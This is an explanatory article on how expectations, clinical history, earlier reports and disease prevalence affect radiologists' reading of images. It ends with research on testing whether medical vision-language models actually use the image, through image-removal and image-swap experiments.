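| 24 radiologists | Find lung nodules on CT | Gorilla | 83% |
| 25 people with no medical training | Find lung nodules on CT | Gorilla | 100% |
| 51 chiropractic students | Report findings on 20 X-rays | Gorilla, in three of the X-rays | 80–90% |
| 699 anaesthetists and trainees | Answer questions about surgical patients online | Gorilla's head in the heart's shadow | 95% |
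| 50 radiologists | Find lung nodules on CT | Large breast mass | 66% |
| 50 radiologists (the same group) | Find lung nodules on CT | Swollen lymph nodes | 30% |

The gorilla experiments are weak evidence of how often radiologists miss disease, because gorillas don't appear in patients' scans and overlooking one is not a misdiagnosis. The 95% figure is even weaker evidence, because the anaesthetists saw the X-ray as one item in a case history, and the researchers only asked them at the end whether they had any comments on the case.

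The last two rows are more useful because the missed findings mattered. Lauren Williams and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to click on nodules in seven chest CT scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues suggest that more radiologists missed the mass than the lymph nodes because it was outside the chest wall and they were searching inside it. They also point out that the two findings are not independent tests, since noticing one might prompt a radiologist to look for more or to stop looking.

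Williams and colleagues then gave other radiologists a list of possible findings that included both of these, and far fewer missed them. The mass was therefore visible, and what radiologists expected to find affected whether they reported it. It is less clear whether the original misses should count as misreadings, because those radiologists had been asked to look for nodules, and some may have seen the mass but considered it outside the task.

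In a similar comparison that Hults and colleagues cite, neuroradiologists read MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions and found the lesions in 39 of them (65%) during routine reading. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients (93%). Every patient had a lesion, so the comparison cannot show how many false alarms the instruction would have caused. Some of the improvement may have come from a lower threshold for reporting a lesion.

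Directing attention doesn't always have this effect. In another study by Williams and colleagues, radiologists read abdominal CT scans after being told that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched the relevant organ more thoroughly but were about as likely to find abnormalities in the other one. On average they found only 1.76 of the four abnormalities. Radiologists routinely check for incidental findings, so they may have kept attending to the other organ.

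Doctors who read radiology reports can miss things in a similar way. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, asked 90 physicians to describe any abnormalities in four written reports, one of which contained a sentence that didn't belong there. When the sentence was a quotation from the television series *Doctor Who*, 75% of the physicians noted it, but only 22% did when it was a normal eye examination in the middle of a CT report. The physicians may have noticed the eye examination and left it out because it described nothing abnormal. Still, the result suggests that doctors can't be relied on to catch a misplaced sentence if it sounds medical and reassuring.

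### The missing clavicle

In all of these experiments, the missed item was present in the image or text, but in a study by E. James Potchen it was a bone absent from the image. Potchen showed 60 chest X-rays to 100 radiologists and asked whether each was normal. One X-ray came from a patient who had no left clavicle (collarbone), and 60% of the radiologists failed to identify that it was missing. *How Do We Think?* (Garzione, 2007) retells the study from Jerome Groopman's book *How Doctors Think*.

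The result depended on why the radiologists thought somebody had taken the X-ray:

| Stated purpose | Missed the absent clavicle |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Annual physical examination | 58% |
| To find a cancer | 17% |

Mentioning an annual physical made almost no difference, presumably because radiologists given no reason for the X-ray already treated it as routine. Mentioning cancer cut the misses by more than two-thirds, perhaps because it led radiologists to check the bones, where cancer can spread. AuntMinnie's *Many significant imaging findings can be overlooked in ED patients* notes that absent bone margins can be a sign that a tumour has destroyed bone.

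This meets the definition of an expectation-driven misreading unusually well, because the evidence was visible, the wrong answer matched what radiologists expect of nearly every patient, and a different expectation changed many radiologists' answers. However, Garzione doesn't say whether the same radiologists read the X-ray for each purpose. If they did, some may have found the gap because they had seen the X-ray before. He also doesn't give false-alarm rates for each purpose, and radiologists looking for cancer may have called more of the normal X-rays abnormal.

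Of these experiments, the one with the missing clavicle is the closest human counterpart to a vision-language model reporting normal anatomy that isn't there. A gorilla or a breast mass is something in the image that could catch the eye, but noticing a missing bone requires comparing the image with what ought to be there, or the left side with the right. A radiologist who calls this X-ray normal makes the same mistake as a model that drafts "the bones are intact." Both give the answer that would be correct for almost any other patient.

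The similarity is limited because Potchen asked a general question, so a radiologist who never thought about the clavicles counted as missing the abnormality. Nobody asked the radiologists whether the left clavicle was present, and nearly all of them would presumably have answered that correctly. A fair comparison would put the general question to the model as well. Saying that the missing clavicle is present, even when asked about it directly, is a more serious failure than any this study found in radiologists.

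Radiologists also overlook bones in everyday practice. *The prevalence and under-diagnosis of vertebral fractures on chest radiograph* found that 67% of patients whose chest X-rays showed fractured vertebrae had not been diagnosed in the original reports. The paper also cites a multinational study of how accurately these fractures are diagnosed on X-rays, in which the false-negative rate was 34%. The patients and images differed, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the effect of attention. But the second figure suggests that many of these fractures are hard to see even for people looking for them.

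Extra anatomy also goes unreported. Hults and colleagues cite a study of people with an extra rib in which only about 25% of the initial CT reports mentioned it. An extra rib rarely matters, so some radiologists may have seen it and chosen to leave it out.

### Whether experience protects

Experience makes radiologists better at finding what they are looking for, but there is only weak evidence that it helps them notice anything else. In Williams and colleagues' nodule experiment, neither years of experience nor the number of chest CTs read each week predicted who would notice the breast mass or the swollen nodes. Kates and colleagues found no significant difference between senior doctors and trainees.

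Some results from two small studies do favour experience. Four of Drew's 24 radiologists noticed the gorilla, compared with none of the 25 people without medical training. Among the chiropractic students, 9 of 26 in their fourth year noticed one of the clearer gorillas, compared with 1 of 25 in their second year. The survey of anaesthetists was much larger, but too few people noticed the gorilla to reveal a modest difference. Nine of the 168 with up to five years of experience noticed it (5.4%), compared with 2 of the 74 with 16 or more (2.7%).

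Expertise could plausibly make unexpected findings easier or harder to notice. An expert knows what normal looks like and may find the search easier, which would leave more attention for anomalies. But experts have also learned to skip parts of the image, and a beginner who isn't sure where to look might notice something there.

Hults and colleagues argue that whether cognitive ability predicts who misses something depends on the kind of miss. People who do worse on tests of vigilance and attention are more likely to miss a second target after finding a first, an error called satisfaction of search. But a meta-analysis of 74 samples found little evidence that cognitive ability predicts inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a truly unexpected object. If that's right, a department could reduce satisfaction of search by selecting or training its readers, but not inattentional blindness.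 Experience could still help indirectly by adding to the things a radiologist thinks to check. For example, a radiologist who has missed an absent clavicle will probably look for clavicles afterwards.

### Checklists, templates and second looks

A checklist seems like a good remedy, since it would make the radiologist look at the bones whatever the request said. AuntMinnie's *A checklist* reports that the Iowa researchers tested one in 2006. Twenty radiologists read 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule, and 30 of the X-rays had real abnormalities. The radiologists worked through a checklist that started with an overall impression and then the lungs, an order based on how radiologists usually search.

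The checklist did not reduce satisfaction of search. Radiologists who used it had an area under the curve of 0.68, compared with 0.75 for those who described their search aloud instead (P < 0.001). Eighteen of the 20 found the checklist tedious and time-consuming. The half who said they would consider using one performed worse than those who would not (0.64 against 0.71). The researchers suspected that the checklist disrupted the radiologists' usual search.

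Another possible reason was that readers had to turn away from the image to use the list. *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, a 2016 study, removed this problem by having 20 radiologists use a spoken checklist while they read 64 chest X-rays. Adding a nodule still made them substantially more reluctant to report other abnormalities (P < 0.001). This would be expected if the nodule raised their threshold for reporting, since a checklist can direct radiologists to the ribs but doesn't change how much evidence they want before reporting a fracture there.

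Experts still recommend checklists. *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 review of mammography, advises radiologists to use them or structured reporting templates to avoid lapses of attention. The chest X-ray trials don't rule out a benefit in mammography, where the search is narrower. They also included only the kinds of abnormality that radiologists expect to report, so they didn't test whether checklists help with unexpected ones. Nobody has repeated the missing-clavicle experiment with a checklist that includes "clavicles". A checklist seems more likely to help there, because the main difficulty is thinking to look.

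Structured reports might work in the same way by requiring an entry for each part of the body. The template's design probably matters, because an empty field for "bones" makes the radiologist write something, while a field already filled in with "normal" lets an unexamined area be reported as normal. The checklist trials cannot settle this because, unlike a report entry, a checklist item does not remain as a claim about the patient after the radiologist ticks it.

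The evidence for a deliberate second search is more encouraging, though limited. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski showed radiologists the places they had looked at for a long time without reporting anything. Looking at those places again improved their performance. But such feedback helps only with abnormalities the radiologists had already looked at, and Wu and Wolfe note that gaze feedback has been less useful in other settings.

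Looking for longer may not help. Garzione reports that many radiologists made both misses and false alarms when they spent more than 38 seconds on an X-ray. The extra time may not have caused the errors, though, because radiologists probably spend longer on X-rays that are hard to read.

Hults and colleagues suggest having somebody with different expectations or a different task read the image again. The missing-clavicle study gives some reason to think this would work. Suppose 58% of radiologists fail to notice the missing clavicle when reading for an annual physical, and 17% when looking for cancer. If the readings are independent, a pair with one radiologist doing each task would both miss it about 10% of the time (0.58 × 0.17), compared with about 34% for two radiologists reading for an annual physical. The true figures would probably be higher, since an abnormality that is hard for one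 radiologist to notice tends to be hard for the next.

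## Measuring how clinical history, earlier reports and disease frequency sway radiologists

Potchen's radiologists missed the absent clavicle far less often when they believed the X-ray was taken to look for cancer. In everyday work, such expectations come from the clinical history on the request, from earlier reports, and from how often a disease turns up. Researchers have varied these three factors while keeping the images the same. Some of their results seem to conflict, mostly because an expectation can change how readily radiologists report disease without changing how well they recognise it.

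### Separating threshold from discrimination

For yes-or-no answers, the usual measure of discrimination is d-prime, written d′. It combines the hit rate (another name for sensitivity) with the false-alarm rate (100% minus specificity). Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the formula along with one for the criterion, which measures the threshold:

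d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reader who guesses has a d′ of 0. A positive criterion means the reader leans towards "no finding", and a negative one towards reporting a finding.

The table applies the formulas to an invented radiologist who reads the same X-rays under three conditions:

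| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects disease to be rare | 70% | 5% | 0.52 + 1.64 = 2.2 | 0.56 |
| Expects disease to be common | 88% | 15% | 1.18 + 1.04 = 2.2 | −0.07 |
| Has a misleading history | 70% | 15% | 0.52 + 1.04 = 1.6 | 0.26 |

When the radiologist expects disease to be common, they find 18 more of every 100 abnormalities, but d′, which measures how well they tell abnormal from normal, stays at 2.2, so only their threshold has changed. With the misleading history, they miss as many abnormalities as when they expect disease to be rare but raise three times as many false alarms, so they have become worse at telling abnormal from normal. A study that counted only misses would give the same result for the misleading history and the expectation that disease is rare.

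d′ can mislead because its formula assumes that readers' suspicion varies as much among diseased patients as among healthy ones. *Disease prevalence and the index of detectability* (Kundel, 2000) compared 12 studies of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, with between 0.9 and 476 cancers per 1,000. d′ was 3.9 where cancer was rare and 1.4 where it was common. Kundel's explanation is that readers were simply stricter where cancer was rare. If suspicion varies more among diseased patients, a stricter threshold raises d′ even when the reader's ability stays the same. For example, d′ would rise from 1.8 to 2.2 if a reader moved from 84% hits and 20% false alarms to 70% and 5%. The area under the curve is a safer measure because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

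### What a clinical history changes

The main argument for giving radiologists a patient's history is that many images are ambiguous without it. Chilcote, in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, compares these images to the drawing that most people see as a vase until somebody tells them to look for two faces.

Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, reviewed 16 articles in which the same readers interpreted the same tests with and without clinical information. Overall, the information improved accuracy, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy in any article. The benefit was smaller in the 10 articles that used patients' actual information than in the six that used plausible information made up by researchers. Experiments with invented histories may therefore exaggerate the benefit, since those histories may hint more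 strongly at the diagnosis than the ones doctors write.

Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, reached a similar conclusion from 20 studies, 16 of them on accuracy. The studies were of moderate quality, with a median score of 4 out of 9. In one of the clearer ones, eight readers interpreted 109 X-rays of various kinds, and the average area under the curve rose from 0.75 without a history to 0.84 with one. In another, five radiologists did no better on 247 chest X-rays with the history. Brady cites a third in which five experienced radiologists improved only from 77% to 80%. They always read without the history first and with it second, so practice may account for some of the gain.

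Information about where to look seems particularly useful. Seven readers in a study by Rickett, Finlay and Jagger interpreted 50 X-rays of injured limbs. They were right in 253 of 350 readings (72%) when the request was worded like "injured hand", and in 281 (80%) when it gave the exact site of the symptoms.

Clinical history should matter less when the image is decisive, and one study of stroke patients fits this. When the request mentioned signs of stroke, radiologists detected 52% of strokes on CT, compared with 38% when it didn't. On MRI, which shows early strokes much more clearly, they detected about 95% either way. The requests weren't randomly assigned, so the patients with informative requests may have had more obvious strokes.

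### When the history misleads

The strongest evidence that a history can cause misreadings comes from a small 1981 study by Doubilet and Herman. They gave readers chest X-rays with subtle but unambiguous findings, along with either an unrelated history or one that suggested the abnormality. Readers found 38% of the abnormalities with the unrelated history and 84% with the suggestive one. Many of the misses therefore fit the definition of expectation-driven misreading. But the study used only seven cases. The history had also suggested all nine false positives, so some of the improvement may have come from a lower threshold for reporting an abnormality.

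Babcook, Norman and Coblentz tested the opposite error, seeing disease because the history mentions it. Four radiologists read 50 equivocal chest X-rays of children, with histories that fitted or contradicted the true diagnosis. On normal X-rays, they reported significantly more signs of bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways, when the history suggested it. The history made no significant difference on X-rays of children who had bronchiolitis. False positives rose and overall performance fell slightly. Castillo and colleagues list this study among those in which a history improved accuracy, but their results table shows the slight fall.

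*Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions*, an earlier experiment by Berbaum and colleagues (1986), was more reassuring. Its abstract reports that plausible but wrong prompts produced very few false positives. Castillo and colleagues excluded the study from their review because they doubted its method.

Real requests from doctors also contain errors. Leslie, Jones and Goddard had two radiologists report on each of 50 CT scans, first knowing only the patient's name, age and sex, and then again with the original request. The request led them to change 19 of the 100 reports, and 10 became more accurate. But the information was wrong in five cases, and in three of those the report became less accurate. Five cases are too few to estimate a reliable rate of harm. Lacson and colleagues later compared the requests for 315 scans with the doctors' own notes, and judged that missing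 or conflicting information could have affected the reading of 135 scans (43%).

In the best-known study of mammograms, published by Joann Elmore and colleagues in 1997, ten radiologists read mammograms from 100 women twice, five months apart. Eighteen of the women had breast cancer. The radiologists had each woman's history for one reading and only her age for the other. According to the University of Washington (1996), nobody told them that the mammograms were the same. The researchers called a history "alerting" if it mentioned a symptom, such as a lump, or breast cancer in the family.

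An alerting history led radiologists to recommend more tests for women without cancer (P = 0.01), and a non-alerting one led them to recommend fewer for women with cancer (P = 0.02). Overall diagnostic accuracy did not change. The history seems to have shifted the radiologists' threshold for recommending tests, which should improve accuracy if the history is informative enough, but in this sample it apparently wasn't. Elmore told the university's press office that radiologists who knew the history were "much less accurate", a much stronger claim than the study's results support.

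The researchers also showed five of the cases a third time with a deliberately false history, a method since used on vision-language models. On average, four of the 10 radiologists then changed their diagnosis, but only one changed a recommendation about biopsy. Radiologists often disagree with their own earlier readings, so some of the four might have changed their diagnosis anyway. A control group that saw the same cases a third time with a true history would have shown how many.

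### Counting the history twice

*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* argues that comparing readings made with and without a history can make the history look helpful when it is harmful. A history contains diagnostic information, so a radiologist who leaned towards whatever it suggested might score better without learning anything more from the image. The doctor who requested the reading already knows the history and would gain nothing from that improvement. The paper proposes measuring the combined accuracy of the history and the reading, then comparing the results for radiologists who knew the history and those who didn't.

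A similar problem can arise when the doctor acts on the report. In the earlier example, symptoms raise the chance of disease from 2% to 30%, which multiplies the odds by 21, and an ambiguous shadow then raises the chance to 81%. Suppose the radiologist uses both and reports that disease is 81% likely. If the doctor assumes that this judgment came from the image alone and adds the symptoms again, the doctor multiplies the odds by 21 a second time and ends up 99% sure. The radiologist can prevent this by describing the finding separately from the conclusion and saying how far the conclusion depends on the history.

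### Reading the image before the history

Elmore and colleagues recommended that radiologists examine the mammogram and form a preliminary conclusion before reading the history. They still wanted the history always available, partly because a lump can affect which further views the radiologist needs. Pesapane, Gnocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Errors in Radiology*, give the same advice for imaging in general, to avoid false positives. The advice is sensible if the main danger is a misleading history. But Elmore and colleagues based it on an experiment that compared readings with and without a history, and did not test whether it matters if radiologists see the history before or after the images.

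In 1994, Berbaum and colleagues tested whether it matters if readers get the clinical history before or after viewing an X-ray. Nine readers interpreted 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children three times, with four months between readings. In one reading they knew only the child's age and sex, in another they read an appropriate history before viewing the X-ray, and in another they read the same history afterward.

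| When readers saw the history | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.675 |
| After the X-ray | 0.693 |
| Before the X-ray | 0.745 |

Reading the history first was significantly better than reading it afterwards or not at all (P < 0.01), while reading it afterwards was not significantly better than never reading it. Because these results are areas under the curve, the history must have improved discrimination and not just lowered the threshold. It probably guided the search, which would explain why it helped so little once the search was over.

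This is the best evidence against reading the image first, but all the histories in the experiment were appropriate. It therefore measured the harm of delaying a good history, but could not show whether delaying a misleading one helps. The right order depends on how often the histories on requests are misleading, which varies between departments and types of scan. An order that suits mammography screening, where most women have no symptoms and the history offers little guidance, may be wrong for an injured wrist.

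A department could try to get both benefits by having the radiologist look at the image, record a brief impression, read the history and then search again. This might not give the full benefit of reading the history first, because a radiologist who has already decided may search less thoroughly the second time. But it would leave a record of what the radiologist saw before the history could influence them, which reviewers of an error usually lack.

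### Repeating an earlier report

The evidence on satisfaction of report is much thinner and consists largely of case reports.

Onder and colleagues describe a man who had repeated neck CTs after cancer of the larynx. The scans included the tops of his lungs, where one report after another noted the same scarring. Radiologists relying on the earlier reports missed a nodule growing inside the scarring until it was large, and a biopsy then showed lung cancer. Expectation is a convincing explanation here because "scarring" was correct at first and only gradually stopped matching the images.

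*An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography* describes a plainly visible round structure that went unreported on three chest X-rays in a row. The case report treats the first miss as a possible error of judgment, but attributes the second and third to the influence of earlier reports. However, a run of identical errors may occur simply because a finding is easy to dismiss. If each radiologist independently had an 80% chance of dismissing the structure as irrelevant, all three would do so about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%).

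An experiment reported in Diagnostic Imaging comes closer to testing the effect of an earlier report. Twelve radiologists read 20 normal and 20 abnormal chest X-rays of patients with a cough. Two weeks later they unknowingly read the same X-rays again, with a note saying that the images had originally been reported as normal. Their readings of individual lobes of the lung changed, but their readings of whole cases did not. The study was about hindsight, though, and the note also described the patients' outcomes, so its effect can't be attributed to the earlier report alone.

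A cleaner experiment would give radiologists the same scans with a correct earlier report, a wrong one or none. It would measure how often radiologists repeat a report's mistake when they would not have made it on their own, and how much correct reports help, which matters because most reports are correct. Pesapane and colleagues recommend reading old reports only after interpreting the images independently, but they still want radiologists to compare the new images with the old ones, which improves accuracy. Delaying the old report probably does less harm than delaying the history, since radiologists can still use the old images to guide their search and see what has changed.

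### When disease is rare

Screening leads radiologists to expect a normal result even when nothing in writing suggests one. Only about three in every 1,000 screening mammograms show cancer, so a radiologist who expects the next one to be normal is nearly always right.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. They took 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names, and slipped them into a Boston hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The added cases raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists shared the work, with a single radiologist reading each test case. Nine months after the last of these readings, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they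 were in a study.

| | Clinic (about 1% cancers) | Laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms on normal mammograms | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Those seven misses are good candidates for expectation-driven misreading because the cancers were clearly visible to radiologists who expected to find cancer.

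In a 2003 laboratory study, Gur and colleagues found that the frequency of disease did not affect radiologists' area under the curve. But radiologists who apply a stricter threshold for calling a case abnormal can miss more disease without changing that measure. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008, they found that radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with the frequency of disease, as they would if the threshold had moved. Egglin and Feinstein had described a similar "context bias" in 1996, after radiologists detected more blood clots on the same lung angiograms when these were mixed with many diseased cases than with few.

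Evans and colleagues' figures do not quite fit a pure change of threshold either. Their results give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the threshold had moved, the false alarm rate in the laboratory would have been about 42%, but it was 27%. The unequal variation Kundel described cannot explain this, because it would make d′ higher in the clinic. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only 50 mammograms of each kind. But radiologists may also discriminate less well amid the interruptions of a working day, in which case the rarity of cancer did not cause all the extra misses. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their two conditions differed in more than prevalence, but they could not have raised the share of cancers to 50% in the clinic without the radiologists noticing.

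Other researchers have avoided this problem by working in the laboratory and changing only what they tell the readers. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal, but told them different things about how many were abnormal. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* analyses viewing times from this kind of experiment and reports that radiologists spent an average of 8–10 seconds on a normal X-ray when they believed nine of the 30 were abnormal, and 17–18 seconds when they believed 22 were. Expecting little disease therefore shortens the search as well as raising the threshold, so a radiologist may stop before looking at the abnormality.

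In *Increasing prevalence expectation in thoracic radiology leads to overcall*, Littlefair and colleagues had 33 radiologists read 47 chest X-rays. The researchers told them that the patients had previously had cancer or were visa applicants, or gave no history. When the radiologists expected more disease, their specificity fell, meaning they raised more false alarms, but Lyu and colleagues note that their sensitivity did not change significantly.

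Readers can respond to rarity only if they know about it. Lyu and colleagues asked people to pick out abnormal "blast" cells, often a sign of leukaemia, among images of white blood cells, and reduced the share of blasts from 50% to 20% without telling them. When participants learned after each answer whether it was right, they became stricter about calling a cell a blast as blasts became rarer, though medical professionals did so less than novices. Without feedback, neither group changed much. In some other tasks without feedback, people became more lenient, calling more purple dots "blue" as blue ones became scarce. Differences in feedback may be one reason laboratory studies of prevalence disagree. Radiologists in a screening clinic seldom get immediate feedback, but they know from experience that cancer is rare.

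Experts may also bring expectations from the clinic that the experimenter did not intend. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, had 10 radiologists and a group of novices search for three kinds of lesion, whose frequencies ranged from 2% to 40% of images. The novices missed all three about equally often. The radiologists missed the most frequent kind more often than the others, the reverse of the usual effect.

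Wolfe writes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that most of the remedies his group tried, mainly with X-rays of luggage, did not work. The exception was brief practice with many targets and full feedback, just before a session in which targets were rare. It seemed to help in the laboratory, and there is some evidence that it helps at airports, but his group had not had the chance to try it in radiology.

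Even if it did work on mammographers, the extra cancers found might not justify the extra false alarms. If it moved mammographers all the way from Evans and colleagues' clinic results to their laboratory results, they would find about five more cancers and raise about 700 more false alarms among 10,000 women, 30 of them with cancer. That is roughly 130 false alarms for each extra cancer, though the true figure is uncertain because the study was too small to measure the change in false alarms precisely. Some screening programmes would accept this trade-off. Others would not, and they could reasonably regard some of the misses as the result of a well-chosen threshold.

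## Testing whether a model's answer depends on the image

The experiments on radiologists mostly kept the images the same and changed what the readers expected. Researchers who test vision-language models often keep the question the same and change or remove the image because, unlike with radiologists, they first need to establish that the image affects the answer at all.

### Why accuracy cannot show image use

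A model can score well on a test of image reading without using the images, most plainly when every question has the same answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) included 452 questions about findings that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays. The correct answer was always yes, so answering yes every time would have scored 100%. A language model that received only the text of the questions scored 91.8%.

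Adding X-rays without the finding helps, especially if researchers report balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, because any constant answer scores 50% on it. But a model can vary its answers with the question without using the image. If it says yes to common findings and no to rare ones, it will beat 50% on any test where the common findings are present more often. To prevent this, a test should ask about each finding in the same words and have each finding present in the same share of X-rays.

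Multiple-choice questions can be even easier to answer without the image. The wrong options may be implausible, and questions from public test sets (benchmarks) may have been in the model's training data.

### Removing the image

The simplest test is to ask the same question without the image. *PathoJev* (2026) reports results for two sizes of a pathology model on the PathVQA benchmark. With images, the smaller model scored 94.6% and the larger one 95.1%. Without images, the smaller model fell to 62.1% and the larger one only to 86.2%, a difference that could not be predicted from their scores with images.

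Removing the image shows only that the larger model could answer without it, not that the model ignores the images it receives. A pathologist who could guess an answer from the question might still look at the slide.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 questions about non-existent images, from chest X-rays to number plates, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without telling them that the images were missing. On average, the models described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the prompt also told them to rely on the visual evidence, this rose to 90–100% for most models. Asked to interpret a chest X-ray that nobody had attached, GPT-5 wrote a structured report describing clear lungs and no acute abnormality. If an upload failed in a hospital, a report like this could falsely reassure a doctor.

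However, when Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of image, without supplying the image, it invented diseases more often than normal results. A model's expected answer is therefore not always "normal". But the prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, which may have suggested that there was something to diagnose.

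Training can make models more likely to decline to answer when the image is blank or wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tests one training method on ten models. The trained models sometimes also refused to answer about valid images, and how often they did so varied from one training run to another.

Asadi and colleagues also ran four leading models on six benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without them. This makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. Guessing would score 20%, so GPT-5.1 beat guessing by 45.5 points with images and by 23.9 without, which is 53% of the original margin. That is still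 a lot, but some of these questions describe the patient's case, and a doctor could also answer some of them correctly from the description.

Researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that a high score on the benchmark doesn't require reading the images, but it doesn't show that the other models ignored them. The small model had practised on questions written in the same way, so it could learn which kinds of option tended to be correct. The radiologists presumably had no such practice.

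The wording of the prompt can affect the result of a removal test. GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing. A tester who asks for a guess may therefore underestimate how well a model can answer without the image.

One remedy is to delete every question that any of the models being compared can answer without the image. When Asadi and colleagues did this to three benchmarks, only about a quarter of the questions remained. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 answered 15.4% correctly with the images, compared with 61.5% on the full set. Random guessing among five options would average 20%, so GPT-5.1 may often have repeated the wrong answer it had given without the image.

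Tests also work better when the questions can't be answered without the image. Radiologists screened 300 questions for this in *MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.9% on them with the image and 9.1% without it. One of the five options let the model decline to answer, which probably explains why its score without the image was below chance.

The main weakness of removal is that the result depends on a model's default answer without a usable image. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with the same picture of random noise, and then with a photograph of a cat. Three of the multimodal models they tested answered "no" to every question about a finding, except those they declined to answer. Their accuracy therefore equalled the share of answered questions for which "no" was correct, and did not measure how they use a real X-ray.

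### Swapping in another patient's image

Swapping in another patient's X-ray avoids this problem because the model still receives a real X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues used same-label swaps, where the correct answer is the same for both patients, and opposite-label swaps, where it is reversed.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly on the original X-rays. After a same-label swap, 78 of the answers stay the same and 22 change. After an opposite-label swap, 54 change. Some of those 54 might have changed with any new X-ray, so the measure subtracts the 22 that changed when they shouldn't have:

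premium = 54 − 22 = 32

Lotfinia and colleagues call this the swap specificity premium. A model that always answers yes has a premium of 0 because neither swap changes its answers. A model that changes its answers at random also scores about 0, because it changes about as many under each swap. The premium can be converted into balanced accuracy, a more familiar measure. The model was right on 78 of the same-label X-rays and 54 of the opposite-label ones, so its balanced accuracy on the new images was 66% (132 of 200).

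The audit covered eight publicly downloadable systems. Five were multimodal models. Two were language models that received only the question, to show how well a model could do from the text alone. The eighth, RAD-DINO, was a classifier that received only the image.

They answered 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 452 asked about marked findings, 1,400 asked about findings that were present in some X-rays and absent in others, and 696 asked whether a sentence from a report, usually with a deliberate error in it, described the X-ray. The swap results come from the 1,852 questions in the first two groups.

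| System | Correct answers kept, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label | Premium | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uses the image** | | | | |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 | 72.2%* |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 | 68.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 | 65.0% |
| **Unstable** | | | | |
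| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 | 46.6% |
| **Ignores the image** | | | | |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0 | 47.9% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (question only) | 100% | 0% | 0 | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (question only) | 100% | 0% | 0 | 40.7% |

*On the 1,852 questions about findings only.

The two text-only systems were bound to fall into the last group because they received no X-rays. LLaVA-Med-7B received every X-ray but fell into the same group because it answered yes every time. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed. All eight systems fell into the same categories on a second set of 1,380 questions from another hospital.

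MedGemma-27B-text scored 55.3% without receiving any X-rays, higher than two of the models that received all of them. It answered yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings, which helped on the 452 questions where yes was always correct. Counting the questions it declined to answer as wrong lowers its score to 49.8%, still above the other two. On the questions that needed the image, Gemma-4-26B's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than the text-only model's, and MedGemma-1.5-4B's was only 4.6 points higher.

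Even the systems that used the image repeated about half of their correct answers when the researchers swapped the X-ray for one with the opposite correct answer. For example, a model might correctly report a pneumothorax in one patient and then report one in a patient who doesn't have it. Some of these errors may be expectation-driven misreadings, but the swap can't distinguish them from cases where the model couldn't recognise the finding, or where it was lost when the researchers shrank the X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels.

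A positive premium also does not by itself show that the model detected the finding, because the new X-ray differs from the old one in other ways. Patients with fluid on the lungs are more likely to have tubes and monitoring wires, and a model that responds to the tubes would also have a positive premium.

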